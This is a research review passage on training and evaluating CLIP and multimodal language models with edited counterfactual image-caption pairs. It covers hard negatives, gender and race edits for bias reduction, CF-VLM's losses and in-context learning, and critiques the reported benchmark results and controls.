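Patel and colleagues also tested filtering the data with a pretrained CLIP model. They scored how well each photograph and each generated image fitted its caption, and kept the 1.4 million examples from CC12M with the highest average scores. Training on these gave 66.1% on SugarCrepe and 8.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.5% and 7.3% for 2.6 million unfiltered examples from CC3M. This suggests that quality matters more than quantity, but the filtered examples came from a different dataset, and the filter removed badly captioned photographs as well as faulty generated images. A random 1.4 million examples from CC12M would have been a better control.

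For TROHN-IMG, Miranda and colleagues filtered the captions instead. They kept the altered captions that two language models rated most plausible and grammatical, then balanced the set so that these ratings did not reveal which caption was the original. They did not check the images. When people checked similar images for the BIVLC benchmark, they rejected 61% of the examples, which Miranda and colleagues take as an estimate of the error rate in TROHN-IMG.

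That estimate combines two kinds of defect. Of 7,512 altered captions, 28% had no suitable image among four attempts. Another 33% had an image that was ambiguous or fitted the original caption at least as well as the photograph did. This happens easily when the edit only adds something. For example, if the altered caption adds balloons above a motorcycle, the new image still shows the motorcycle that the original caption describes, and training wrongly penalizes that match. The error rate in TROHN-IMG may be higher, because it has only one attempt per caption, or lower, because its captions are more plausible.

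Despite these errors, the model fine-tuned on TROHN-IMG got 69.3% of BIVLC sets completely correct, compared with 61.0% for the one fine-tuned on a similar number of ordinary COCO pairs. Hard negatives can therefore help even if more than half of them are faulty. Miranda and colleagues suspect that the errors limited the gain, but they did not train on a cleaned version to test this.

### Mixing with real data

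*Enhancing Multimodal Compositional Reasoning of Visual Language Models with Generative Negative Mining*, by Sahin, Li and colleagues (2023), uses an earlier form of minimal editing. A segmentation model outlines an object in a COCO photograph, ChatGPT suggests a replacement and Stable Diffusion redraws the outlined area. One filter discards images that do not fit their captions, and another discards edits that barely change the picture. Together they removed half of the 164,000 edited images. Edits commonly failed when the outline was wrong, the object was very small or the scene contained several similar objects, since changing one plate among many hardly alters the meaning.

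To limit the harm from the remaining errors, Sahin and colleagues filled half of each training batch with ordinary COCO pairs. They compared this mixture with COCO alone on Winoground:

| Training | Both captions right | Both images right | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 30.75% | 11.0% | 8.75% |
| COCO only | 30.75% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Half COCO, half edited | 34.25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

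The edited images improved the choice of captions, but the difference in the last column is only two sets out of 400. On BIVLC, the same model scored 58.0%, below the 61.0% that Miranda and colleagues got by fine-tuning on COCO alone, although the two models' training settings differed. CLIP also got worse at things the edits did not cover. Its accuracy on relations in VL-Checklist, another benchmark, fell from 58.2% to 53.8%, much as incomplete edits hurt Joshi and He's text models on other types of edit.

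Mixing in real data may help a model keep its earlier abilities. In tests by Patel and colleagues, the model from generative negative mining scored 61.4% on ImageNet, close to the original model's 63.3%, while a pretrained model fine-tuned with TripletCLIP fell to 45.9%. But CLIP also fell, to 50.0%, when they fine-tuned it without hard negatives, so most of TripletCLIP's loss probably came from the training data or settings. Sahin and colleagues tested only one mixing ratio, so it is unclear how much real data is needed.

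Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is another way to limit such losses. In *CLoVe*, Castro, Ziai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP with wrong captions, which reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 53.1%. Averaging the two models' weights, with 60% on the fine-tuned model, raised accuracy to 62.8%. It lowered the mean score on SugarCrepe's three main categories by about 2.6 points, but that score was still almost 11 points above the original model's. The same averaging might reduce the losses from training on edited images.

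### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests confirm that gains from training on wrong captions can be narrow. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 pairs of images that differ in whether one object is present. They then used captions that also mention something absent, such as "a beach with no people", to search for images. Adding the negation lowered NegCLIP's accuracy by 23 points, the largest drop among the five CLIP models they tested. Even a model trained specifically on negated captions lost 18 points.

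TripletCLIP and generative negative mining also improve little on pretrained CLIP in a newer comparison. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) reports that pretrained CLIP averaged 41.0% across three tests, while the two methods each averaged 41.6%. The paper's own method, which concentrates on the text, reached 43.9%. TripletCLIP improved by 4.7 points on one test but scored lower on the other two.

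SugarCrepe has become less convincing as a test. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that SugarCrepe's photographs and captions come from COCO, the source of much of the training data, so some methods may score better because they trained on similar material. The paper's preferred test is SugarCrepe++, which adds a second correct caption in different words so that a model cannot succeed by noticing small differences in wording.

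Tests that use generated images can also be unfair. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* reports that in some benchmarks, models can easily tell the generated wrong images from the real right ones. It argues that filtering out the known differences is not enough, because another model may find new ones. It instead recommends adding more negatives and requiring models to match images and captions in both directions, as BIVLC and VisMin do.

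Newer work tends to use minimal edits. *MinCU* (2026) uses a recent image editor to make 2,000 test pairs, 500 for each of VisMin's four types of change. It edits photographs even to change counts and relations, which VisMin could change only in synthetic scenes. People still have to remove bad or ambiguous pairs.

*Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal edits for training. Its loss aligns the change between two images with the change between their captions, for example when a red ball becomes blue. COCO-Counterfactuals made a similar comparison to select its images. Training on this comparison can teach a model to respond to side effects of the edits, as gradient supervision can.

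## Changing the gender or race of people in images: SocialCounterfactuals and Pinpoint Counterfactuals

A photograph of a doctor should match the word "doctor" equally well whatever the doctor's gender or race. CLIP and similar models often fail at this because the web images they train on show some groups in some jobs much more often than others, so the models learn to use a person's appearance to guess the job. A label-preserving edit can break this link by changing the person's gender or race but not the job, so that the caption "a doctor" still fits.

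Training on such edits has made search results more balanced in several studies, usually with some loss of general accuracy. The size of the improvement is uncertain because generators often change more than they should and bias scores depend heavily on the test images.

### Measuring bias in search results

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, gave models a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and counted which groups appeared in the top K images. For each group a,

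Skew_a@K = ln(p_a / d_a),

where p_a is the group's share of the results and d_a is the share it should have. MaxSkew@K is the skew of the most over-represented group. With six races and two genders there are 12 groups, so each should appear once in the top 12. If three of the 12 images show Black men and no other group appears more often, MaxSkew is ln(3/12 ÷ 1/12) = ln 3, or 1.10. A perfectly even list scores 0.

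Bias@K measures only gender. For each query it computes (m − w)/(m + w), where m and w are the numbers of images of men and women, and then averages over queries. A query that returns seven images of men and five of women scores 0.17. Opposite biases cancel, so a model that returns only men for "mechanic" and only women for "nurse" scores 0 over the two queries.

With so few results, chance alone produces a high MaxSkew. In a random sample of 12 images from 12 equally large groups, the most common group usually has two to four images, and MaxSkew averages about 1.0.

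### How SocialCounterfactuals makes its images

Howard and colleagues combined 260 occupations with pairs of attributes drawn from race, gender and physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). One set of captions might include both "A White male construction worker" and "An Indian female construction worker". Stable Diffusion generated all the images in a set together, sharing attention maps to keep the scene similar, as in COCO-Counterfactuals. It made 100 versions of each set, or 5.4 million images in total.

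Three filters reduced these to 170,832 images in 13,824 sets, covering 158 occupations. The first filter, which removed 93% of the sets, used CLIP to check that each image fitted its caption and resembled the others in its set. The second removed sexual and other unsafe content. The third kept a set only if CLIP could recognize the intended attributes in enough of its images. For sets that vary race and gender, CLIP had to recognize the gender in all 12 images.

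A manual check of 1,200 images before the third filter found that 90.8% showed the right job, race and gender, compared with 97.5% after that filter. Failure rates differed between groups. Before the third filter, the generator failed to produce a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, but it never failed to produce a man in those meant to show Middle Eastern men.

### What training on SocialCounterfactuals changed

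Howard and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 80% of the occupations and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results for race and gender. NDKL, a third measure, compares the mix of groups in result lists of up to 144 images with an even mix, and a lower score is better.

| Model | MaxSkew@12, before | After | NDKL, before | After | Bias@12, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
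| CLIP | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| ALIP | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| FLAVA | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Before training, CLIP and FLAVA had about the same MaxSkew as random picks, so their averages alone are poor evidence of bias. After training, they scored well below chance, which a model can do by ranking all 12 versions of one scene together, since this puts one image from each group in the top 12. Part of the improvement may therefore come from treating images of the same scene alike, which would help less in a collection of unrelated photographs. The evidence is stronger for ALIP, which started well above chance and whose NDKL halved. Bias@12 moved towards men in all three models, and for ALIP and FLAVA it ended further from zero.

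Tests on real photographs suggest a smaller benefit. CLIP's MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender, which shows people at work, and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, which shows people in 24 kinds of scene. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.4%. On Flickr30k, CLIP became two points better at finding captions and two points worse at finding images. Howard and colleagues suggest that mixing in real data might reduce the declines in performance. They report no comparison with fine-tuning on generated images without the counterfactual pairing, so it is unclear how much of each change the pairing caused.

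### Clothes, sports and other side effects

Image generators themselves reproduce strong stereotypes. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that the models drew men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male jobs and in 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. Naming the gender in the prompt mostly corrects the numbers of men and women, but the generator may still give men and women different clothes, poses and settings.

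In SocialCounterfactuals, "football player" produced images of American football for White, Black and Latino people but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) points to images from the same dataset in which "tattooed" also removed a man's shirt and "old" turned the picture black and white.

The harm from such side effects should depend on the caption. If both versions of an image have the caption "a football player", training teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between them, including the sport shown. The model may lose a useful clue, but it does not learn the stereotype. If the captions name the person's race, the sport helps to predict which caption is right, so the model can learn the generator's stereotype as a new shortcut. The captions in SocialCounterfactuals name race and gender, and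 Howard and colleagues did not compare them with neutral captions.

### How Pinpoint Counterfactuals limits the edit

Sirotkin and colleagues started with real photographs from the web dataset CC3M and redrew only the skin, leaving hair, clothes and background unchanged. One segmentation model marks the people and another marks visible skin. An inpainting model called BrushNet then redraws the area where the two overlap, using a short prompt such as "A photo of a woman".

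The program makes a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs, so one of the two usually keeps the original gender. Both versions carry BrushNet's traces, so a model can't use those traces to tell them apart. For the captions, the program uses a word list that changes "actor" to "actress" and leaves words like "person" alone. The edit therefore preserves the label when the caption is neutral and changes it when the caption is gendered.

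Pinpoint's edited images were closer to real CC3M photographs than the alternatives were, as measured by FID, a distance between sets of images. Pinpoint scored 17.0, images generated entirely from CC3M captions 32.6, COCO-Counterfactuals 39.3 and SocialCounterfactuals 54.9. This comparison favours Pinpoint, because most of each edited image is unchanged from a CC3M photograph, while the last two datasets show different subjects. By CMMD, a newer distance, the images generated from captions were closer to the real ones than Pinpoint's were (0.25 against 0.36). SocialCounterfactuals scored higher than real photographs on one aesthetic measure, so that measure evidently does not capture realism.

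The method still makes unintended changes inside the mask, such as adding make-up to women and beards to men. It also gives everyone in a picture the same gender, distorts some faces that are not upright and occasionally adds a camera.

### Fine-tuning on Pinpoint's images

Sirotkin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten training sets containing real images, edited images or both. Some edits change the person's gender, while others redraw the skin but keep the gender, as a control for the effect of the editor itself. For the original model and eight of the ten sets, the table shows accuracy on ImageNet, the share of men and women whose gender CLIP classified correctly, and the difference between men and women in how often CLIP recognized their occupation. The last column averages the published differences for six occupations, in percentage points.

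| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | Men | Women | Occupation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 5.9 |
| Real men and women | 70.0% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 6.4 |
| Real women, men made from women | 69.1% | 81.1% | 100.0% | 3.9 |
| Real women, men redrawn as men | 69.6% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 5.3 |
| Real men, women made from men | 69.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 4.5 |
| Real men, women redrawn as women | 69.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 4.8 |
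| Edited only, all genders changed | 67.7% | 29.5% | 98.3% | 3.0 |
| Edited only, all genders kept | 68.5% | 95.7% | 99.1% | 5.7 |
| All of the above images | 63.3% | 97.1% | 91.2% | 6.5 |

In all three matched comparisons, changing the gender gave a smaller occupation gap than redrawing the same gender. This is good evidence that changing the gender itself helps, not just training on edited images, although one difference is only 0.3 points and the results appear to come from single training runs.

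The gap between men and women can shrink even as recognition gets worse. When CLIP was trained with only gender-changed images, the gap for doctors almost disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 28% to 15% for male doctors and from 22% to 14% for female doctors.

The same training set made CLIP misclassify most men. It shows every man with a woman's hair and clothes, and every woman with a man's. Because it contains no original images, it reverses the usual link between clothes and gender instead of breaking it. This reversal cannot fully explain the errors, since accuracy for women hardly changed. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that CLIP recognizes gender mainly from clothes and context. They do not explain why combining all the images lowered ImageNet accuracy so much.

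They also measured "person preference", how often CLIP matches a photograph to "a photo of a person" rather than "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". Before fine-tuning, it was 73% for men and 5% for women. Fine-tuning on real photographs of men and images of women made from photographs of men raised it to 99% for men and 98% for women. But fine-tuning on images of women redrawn as women also raised it to 84% and 96%, so most of the gain did not require changing gender.

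The study did not fine-tune a model on SocialCounterfactuals, so it offers no direct evidence that editing only the skin reduces bias more than generating whole images.

### Neutral captions in They're All Doctors

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, kept the captions neutral. A language model wrote about 8,300 captions, such as "A nurse preparing medication in a hospital's patient room", covering some 270 professions. For each caption, a diffusion model generated three images of varied people. A segmentation model then marked the hair, face, arms and legs in each image, and an inpainting model replaced them four times, producing about 100,000 images in total.

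Abdel Magid and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss and a second loss that pulls the versions of each image together. They then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to preserve more of CLIP's general ability.

On FairFace, a dataset of cropped faces, the MaxSkew of the larger of two CLIP models fell from 0.26 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.41 to 0.25 for race. A gender skew of 0.26 means that 65% of results show the same gender, and a skew of 0.13 means that 57% do. On PATA, whose photographs include the surroundings, MaxSkew fell less, from 0.18 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.39 for race. Even after the averaging, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 61%, though retrieval on Flickr stayed at 86%.

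You can tell little about someone's job from a cropped face, so a model that ranked the faces at random would do very well on FairFace. The PATA results are more convincing because recognition also improved there. The average share of images matched to the right description rose by four points, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from eight points to six.

The extra loss contributed little, lowering MaxSkew for race on PATA only from 0.41 to 0.39. Training on four versions per caption instead of two lowered the race score on FairFace from 0.26 to 0.24. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test the first-stage images alone. These images already showed varied people with neutral captions, so it is unclear how much the inpainting added.

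Some edits failed badly. For "doctor administering a vaccine to a patient", the program replaced the patient and left the doctor unchanged. Many of the women also wore earrings, although the prompts excluded jewellery. Abdel Magid and colleagues reply that the details inside the mask matter less as long as they vary enough, because no caption given to the model mentions gender. This argument is reasonable for earrings, which do not help to predict a neutral caption, but not for edits to the wrong person.

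### When bias scores depend on the images

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, tested a search program that compares only the words of captions, after replacing all gendered words with neutral ones. On COCO it had a MaxSkew@25 of 0.29, about the same as CLIP's 0.28 and well above the 0.15 of a random ranking. Although the program has no information about anyone's gender, its results are uneven because COCO's sports scenes show disproportionately many men and its kitchen scenes disproportionately many women. With equal numbers of men and women, it still scored 0.25.

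To remove this effect, Smith and colleagues made a contrast set in which each scene appears once with a man and once with a woman. They cut the person out of a COCO photograph, edited the cutout with InstructPix2Pix and pasted it back. A filter kept an edit if enough of its nearest neighbours in CLIP's vector space were real images and showed the intended gender. This left 7,946 images of 3,973 scenes.

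Five versions of CLIP had bias scores of 0.23 to 0.29 on the original photographs and 0.22 to 0.24 on the contrast set. Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the measured bias comes from backgrounds. The paired design could also contribute to the lower scores, since returning both versions of a scene balances the results for any model. The contrast set barely separates the models. For example, a version from which researchers had removed the features most related to gender scored 0.04 below ordinary CLIP on the photographs but only 0.01 below it on the contrast set.

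Filtering can also hide bias. Sirotkin and colleagues measured how much better CLIP classified women's gender than men's. The difference was 14.4 points on real photographs, 5.0 on Pinpoint's images and 0.5 on SocialCounterfactuals. They attribute the small difference on SocialCounterfactuals to stereotypes in the images. A simpler explanation is that SocialCounterfactuals excludes sets in which CLIP could not recognize everyone's gender, so a model of the same family was bound to do well on the rest.

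Using real photographs does not solve the problem, because the objects in them are also correlated with gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture. The classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time on four common benchmarks. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured gender bias of LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model, by 20% on average, while changing the lighting, which is less related to gender, had little effect. These changes are relative, so they can look large when the original bias is small. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editors because such tools add their own biases. They recommend publishing sensitivity tests like these with every bias score.

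### Multimodal language models in 2025 and 2026

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a much better editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, to change only the face. They made ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, varying race and gender, and 97.9% of the versions showed the intended combination. Some edits still changed the person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar.

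Researchers showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more. The models favoured men over women, and often White men over other groups. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they favoured women. One group won nearly every income comparison in 71% of the group pairs for GPT-5 and 79% for Gemini. However, a forced choice exaggerates small preferences, because a slight but consistent preference wins every time.

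Chen and colleagues also asked Gemini to pick a salary range for one person at a time. They measured how far each group's answers differed from the overall distribution, with 0 meaning no difference. On ordinary photographs from another benchmark, the figures were 11.7 for men and 7.5 for women, compared with 4.7 and 4.2 on the edited photographs. This suggests that background and clothing account for part, but not all, of the apparent bias. For education, the edited photographs showed larger differences for some races.

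This study tests models without training them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues that built a counterfactual dataset to reduce social bias in multimodal language models.

### Visible cues and social categories

All of these methods sort people by appearance, and critics object that gender and race are social identities that an image cannot establish. Using two genders and a handful of races also leaves many people out. The researchers largely accept this. Howard and colleagues refer to "perceived" gender and race, and explain that they chose categories the generator could draw. They also tried religion, but dropped it because the people Stable Diffusion drew for different religions differed mostly in race.

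Smith and colleagues tried the less binary prompts "masculine" and "feminine", but the edits were often unusable. They warn that their method may reinforce stereotypes and erase non-binary people. Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot with androgynous faces, but their main tests use two genders.

Abdel Magid and colleagues answer that they use the categories only to vary the images, since the model trains on neutral captions. This doesn't address testing, where they still count results by annotated race and gender. For testing, they suggest grouping people by visible features such as skin tone instead of assigning them a race.

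## Fine-tuning and prompting multimodal language models with edited pairs

Multimodal language models can learn from edited pairs through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights on the pairs, as in the methods described so far. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, without changing the weights. Researchers have reported gains with both, but their comparisons often don't show how much of the gain came from the edits themselves.

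### How CF-VLM makes and uses its pairs

In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about two million counterfactual image-text pairs and trained CLIP and two multimodal language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with it. A language model first rewrites a caption, changing either one attribute or one causal link. If the caption describes a young woman who hits a ball and sends it flying, the new version might describe an old woman, or have the young woman miss so that the ball drops to the ground. SDXL, a diffusion model, then generates the matching image, using masks and attention control to keep the change local. Each original gets four edited images with captions.

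CF-VLM uses these edits in two ways. A joint edit changes both the image and the caption, so a red apple captioned "a red apple" becomes a green apple captioned "a green apple". A minimal edit changes only the image and keeps the caption "a red apple", which is now wrong.

If S(I, T) is the cosine similarity between an image and a text, the training loss is

L = L_align + 0.45 L_joint + 0.55 L_min.

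L_align is CLIP's usual contrastive loss on the original pairs. The other two terms are

L_joint = (1/K) Σ_k max(0, S(I_k, T_k) − S(I, T) + 0.25)

L_min = max(0, max_j S(I_j, T) − S(I, T) + 0.30),

where (I, T) is the original pair, (I_k, T_k) are its K joint edits and I_j are its minimally edited images. L_min is zero once the original image fits its caption better than every edited image does, by at least 0.30.

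L_joint is harder to justify. Suppose the red apple and the green apple each score 0.3 with their own captions. Both matches are correct, yet the loss is 0.25, and it reaches zero only if the green pair scores at least 0.25 lower than the red one. VisMin and TripletCLIP instead treat an edited image and its caption as a correct pair. CF-VLM's loss doesn't reward a model for matching the green apple with "a green apple", so the model could reduce both new terms by giving a low score to any image with traces of being generated by SDXL.

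L_min is instead vulnerable to a single failed edit, because it uses only the edited image that best fits the original caption. If the apple is still red in one edited image, the loss will probably select that image and train the model to reject a correct match.

### CF-VLM's results by model

The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks in which a model chooses between a correct caption and an altered one, in percent:

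| Model | Training | ConMe | ARO | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None (pretrained) | 49.7 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| CLIP | Original pairs | 54.4 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| CLIP | CF-VLM | 59.1 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-VL | None (pretrained) | 79.5 | 79.9 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-VL | Original pairs | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen-VL | Original pairs and wrong captions | 84.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-VL | CF-VLM | 87.6 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
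| LLaVA-1.5 | None (pretrained) | 59.5 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original pairs | 61.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original pairs and wrong captions | 63.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CF-VLM | 65.3 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

CF-VLM did best with all three models. On ARO, it beat training on original pairs by 18 points for CLIP, 6 for Qwen-VL and 3 for LLaVA. Its training losses compare an image vector with a text vector, as CLIP does, and the paper gives no separate version for the two language models.

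Some of these gains may come from a bias against altered captions. L_joint always trains the model to give the pair with the altered caption a lower score, and the altered caption is always wrong in all three benchmarks. Training on TROHN-TEXT created such a bias. Zhang and colleagues did not use a test that would reveal it, such as BIVLC. On POPE, where the model must say whether an object is present in a photograph and has no altered caption to reject, CF-VLM improved Qwen-VL by only about 0.5 to 1.2 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

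CF-VLM's CLIP model also scored just 8.8% on ImageNet, while pretrained models of the same size score about 63%. The paper describes fine-tuning a pretrained model, so either training erased most of its general ability or this score comes from a model trained from scratch.

The ablations, all with CLIP, suggest that edited images and edited captions complement each other. Accuracy on ConMe rose from 54.4% to 55.9% with edited captions alone, to 56.1% with edited images alone, and to 59.1% with both. Leaving out one type of edit mostly hurt the matching skill. Accuracy on replaced objects fell by 2.9 points without object edits, accuracy on attributes fell by 2.2 points without attribute edits, and accuracy on relations fell by 3.3 points without relation edits.

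The loss ablation is less informative. Accuracy on ConMe fell from 59.1% to 58.0% without L_joint, to 57.9% without L_min and to 57.3% without L_align. L_align alone reached 56.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning with the same loss scored 54.4% elsewhere in the paper. This unexplained 1.8-point difference is larger than the effect of removing either counterfactual loss.

It is also unclear how many edits per original the best model used. The main experiments section lists its scores under one counterfactual example per original, while an appendix lists the same scores under four. In the appendix, one example gave 57.9% on replaced objects and four gave 60.4%.

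### Comparing 10,000 pairs from each source

Zhang and colleagues assessed the quality of their data by comparing it with five alternatives, using 10,000 pairs from each. For the human-edited set, people altered COCO photographs in Photoshop and two annotators checked the captions. This set had only 2,000 distinct pairs, so the researchers resampled them to reach 10,000. They then trained CLIP on each set together with the same 10,000 original pairs.

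| Source | Variety of objects (higher is better) | Distance from real web data (lower is better) | ConMe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 4.10 | 0.05 | 59.2% |
| CF-VLM | 3.90 | 0.10 | 58.9% |
| DALL-E 2 images with new captions | 3.70 | 0.13 | 58.2% |
| Captions edited by prompting, original images | 3.60 | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Captions with swapped words, original images | 3.50 | 0.18 | 57.2% |
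| Cropping, flipping and colour changes | 3.30 | 0.22 | 56.8% |

All the quality checks were automated, and nobody rated the images. The image model DINOv2 and the text-analysis program spaCy identified objects, colours and actions, and CLIP scored how well each image fitted its caption. None of these measures tests whether an edit made the intended change and left the rest alone. The CLIP scores are also puzzlingly high. They average 0.92 for CF-VLM and 0.95 for the human edits, whereas CLIP's cosine similarity is usually around 0.3 even for a good match.

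The comparison links quality to training gains, since the sources rank in the same order in every column. However, the sources also differ in other ways. Two change only the caption, and the last makes no counterfactual edit. The paper labels the word-swapping source "TripletCLIP", but TripletCLIP itself also uses new images. Among the three sources with both new images and new captions, accuracy varied by only one point. The 0.3-point difference between human edits and CF-VLM is within the normal variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points in a similar experiment.

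These small sets also did almost as well as the full training data, which gave 59.1%. If that result is reliable, a few thousand edits are nearly as useful as two million, and a few thousand is few enough to check by hand.

### Editing text and image together: sentiment in posts

Some labels depend on both the text and the image, so changing only one can leave an edit incomplete. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (Liu, Ma and Ling, 2025) addresses such a task. Given a Twitter post and its image, a model must decide whether the sentiment towards a named person or thing is positive, neutral or negative.

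One of their examples is a post that mentions Jermon Bushrod, an American football player. The image has a dim background, which suggests negative sentiment. But the text contains "all" and "from", which are common in positive training posts, so a model may use them as a shortcut and answer "positive".

For a sentiment-reversing edit, GPT-4o rewrites the words that express the sentiment towards Bushrod and leaves the context, including "all" and "from", unchanged. It also receives a description of the image and writes an editing instruction, such as brightening the background, which InstructPix2Pix then carries out. The program makes a version for each of the two other labels, so every post has one positive, one neutral and one negative version. Any context word that the edits leave unchanged therefore occurs equally often with all three labels.

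If the program changed only the text, the dim background would also occur equally often with all three labels. The model would learn to ignore the background, much as the classifier in the traffic-light example learned to ignore the lamp's position.

Sentiment-preserving edits change only the text. They replace some of the biased context words with synonyms, insert synonyms, swap words or delete them. In the Bushrod post, such an edit might delete "all" and leave the image and label unchanged.

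Liu and colleagues also added a contrastive loss that pulls posts with the same label together and pushes posts with different labels apart. It gives more weight to differently labelled posts that the model represents similarly, as it may do with a post and its sentiment-reversed version. The table shows accuracy on two Twitter datasets, in percent:

| Training | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 |
|---|---|---|
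| Both kinds of edit | 80.84 | 75.54 |
| Reversing edits only | 79.93 | 74.88 |
| Preserving edits only | 79.33 | 74.49 |
| No edits | 79.13 | 74.32 |
| Both kinds, without the contrastive loss | 79.61 | 74.11 |

Reversing edits helped more than preserving ones, but all the differences were below two points. When Liu and colleagues added their method to three existing models, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

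The experiments did not pair reversing edits with the original images, so they provide no direct evidence that the image has to change too. The text probably matters more, since a text-only model reached 74.2% on Twitter-2015, compared with 59.5% for an image-only model. No human check of the edits is reported. All the tests are in-domain, so they don't show whether the model stopped relying on words like "all". Posts whose context words point to the wrong label would be a better test.

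### Showing edited examples in the prompt

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put examples in the prompt without changing the models' weights. They asked models to count an animal's legs, name its colour, identify the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faces or describe where one object is relative to another. Of their 1,160 images, 650 show what one would expect and 510 show something unexpected, such as a peacock with three legs. The prompt contained up to 32 other images from the same task, each with its question and correct answer. These examples mixed ordinary and edited images and covered the possible answers about equally.

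With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on images that contradict prior knowledge and by 2.9 points on ordinary images. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images but lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1% on animals with an unusual number of legs. The models evidently already had some ability to count legs but tended to give the usual number.

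Further tests on counting legs with Qwen3-VL 32B show which examples helped. Accuracy here covers ordinary and edited animals together:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 animals, counting legs | 54.4% |
| 16 pictures of simple shapes, counting shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 animals, naming colours | 34.6% |
| 16 traffic signs, naming shapes | 25.2% |
| 16 blank images with the leg-counting questions and answers | 28.4% |

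Counting simple shapes gave about half the full gain, so a large part of the benefit did not require edited animals. Wang and colleagues did not test a prompt with only ordinary animals, which would have shown what the edited ones added.

In another experiment, blocking the parts of the model's image representation that identified the animal raised counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3% without any examples, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Recognizing the animal therefore seems to cause some of the errors.

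Examples help less when the model lacks the underlying skill. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. On pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples improved results for some numbers and worsened them for others. Small models also benefited less, and some got much worse with 16 examples, possibly because the prompts were long.

Wrong answers in the prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. On pictures of simple shapes, 32 examples with shuffled answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B from 81.1% to 57.5%, but that of the 2B version only from 63.7% to 63.4%. Shuffling makes most of the answers wrong, so a few failed edits should reduce accuracy less. Still, the result suggests that larger models are more sensitive to such errors because they learn more from the examples.

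### Why the ordinary images also came from Gemini

Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to make the edits. If the ordinary images had been untouched photographs, a difference in accuracy between the two groups could have been due to Gemini's style instead of the unusual content. Examples in the prompt would have added to the problem, because a model could have learned from them that the usual answer is wrong whenever an image looks like Gemini's work.

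They therefore had Gemini reproduce the photographs without changing the answer. For colours and traffic signs, it generated the ordinary images from scratch. This works like a null edit, but imperfectly, because Gemini typically processed the edited images twice and the ordinary ones once.

In the direction task, the groups also differ in that all the edited objects face up or down and none of the ordinary ones do. The gain on edited images may therefore reflect a tendency not to answer "up" or "down", whatever the object.

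### How many of Gemini's edits people accepted

Two of the researchers independently answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer. They kept an edited image only if both gave the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

| What the edit changes | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
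| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

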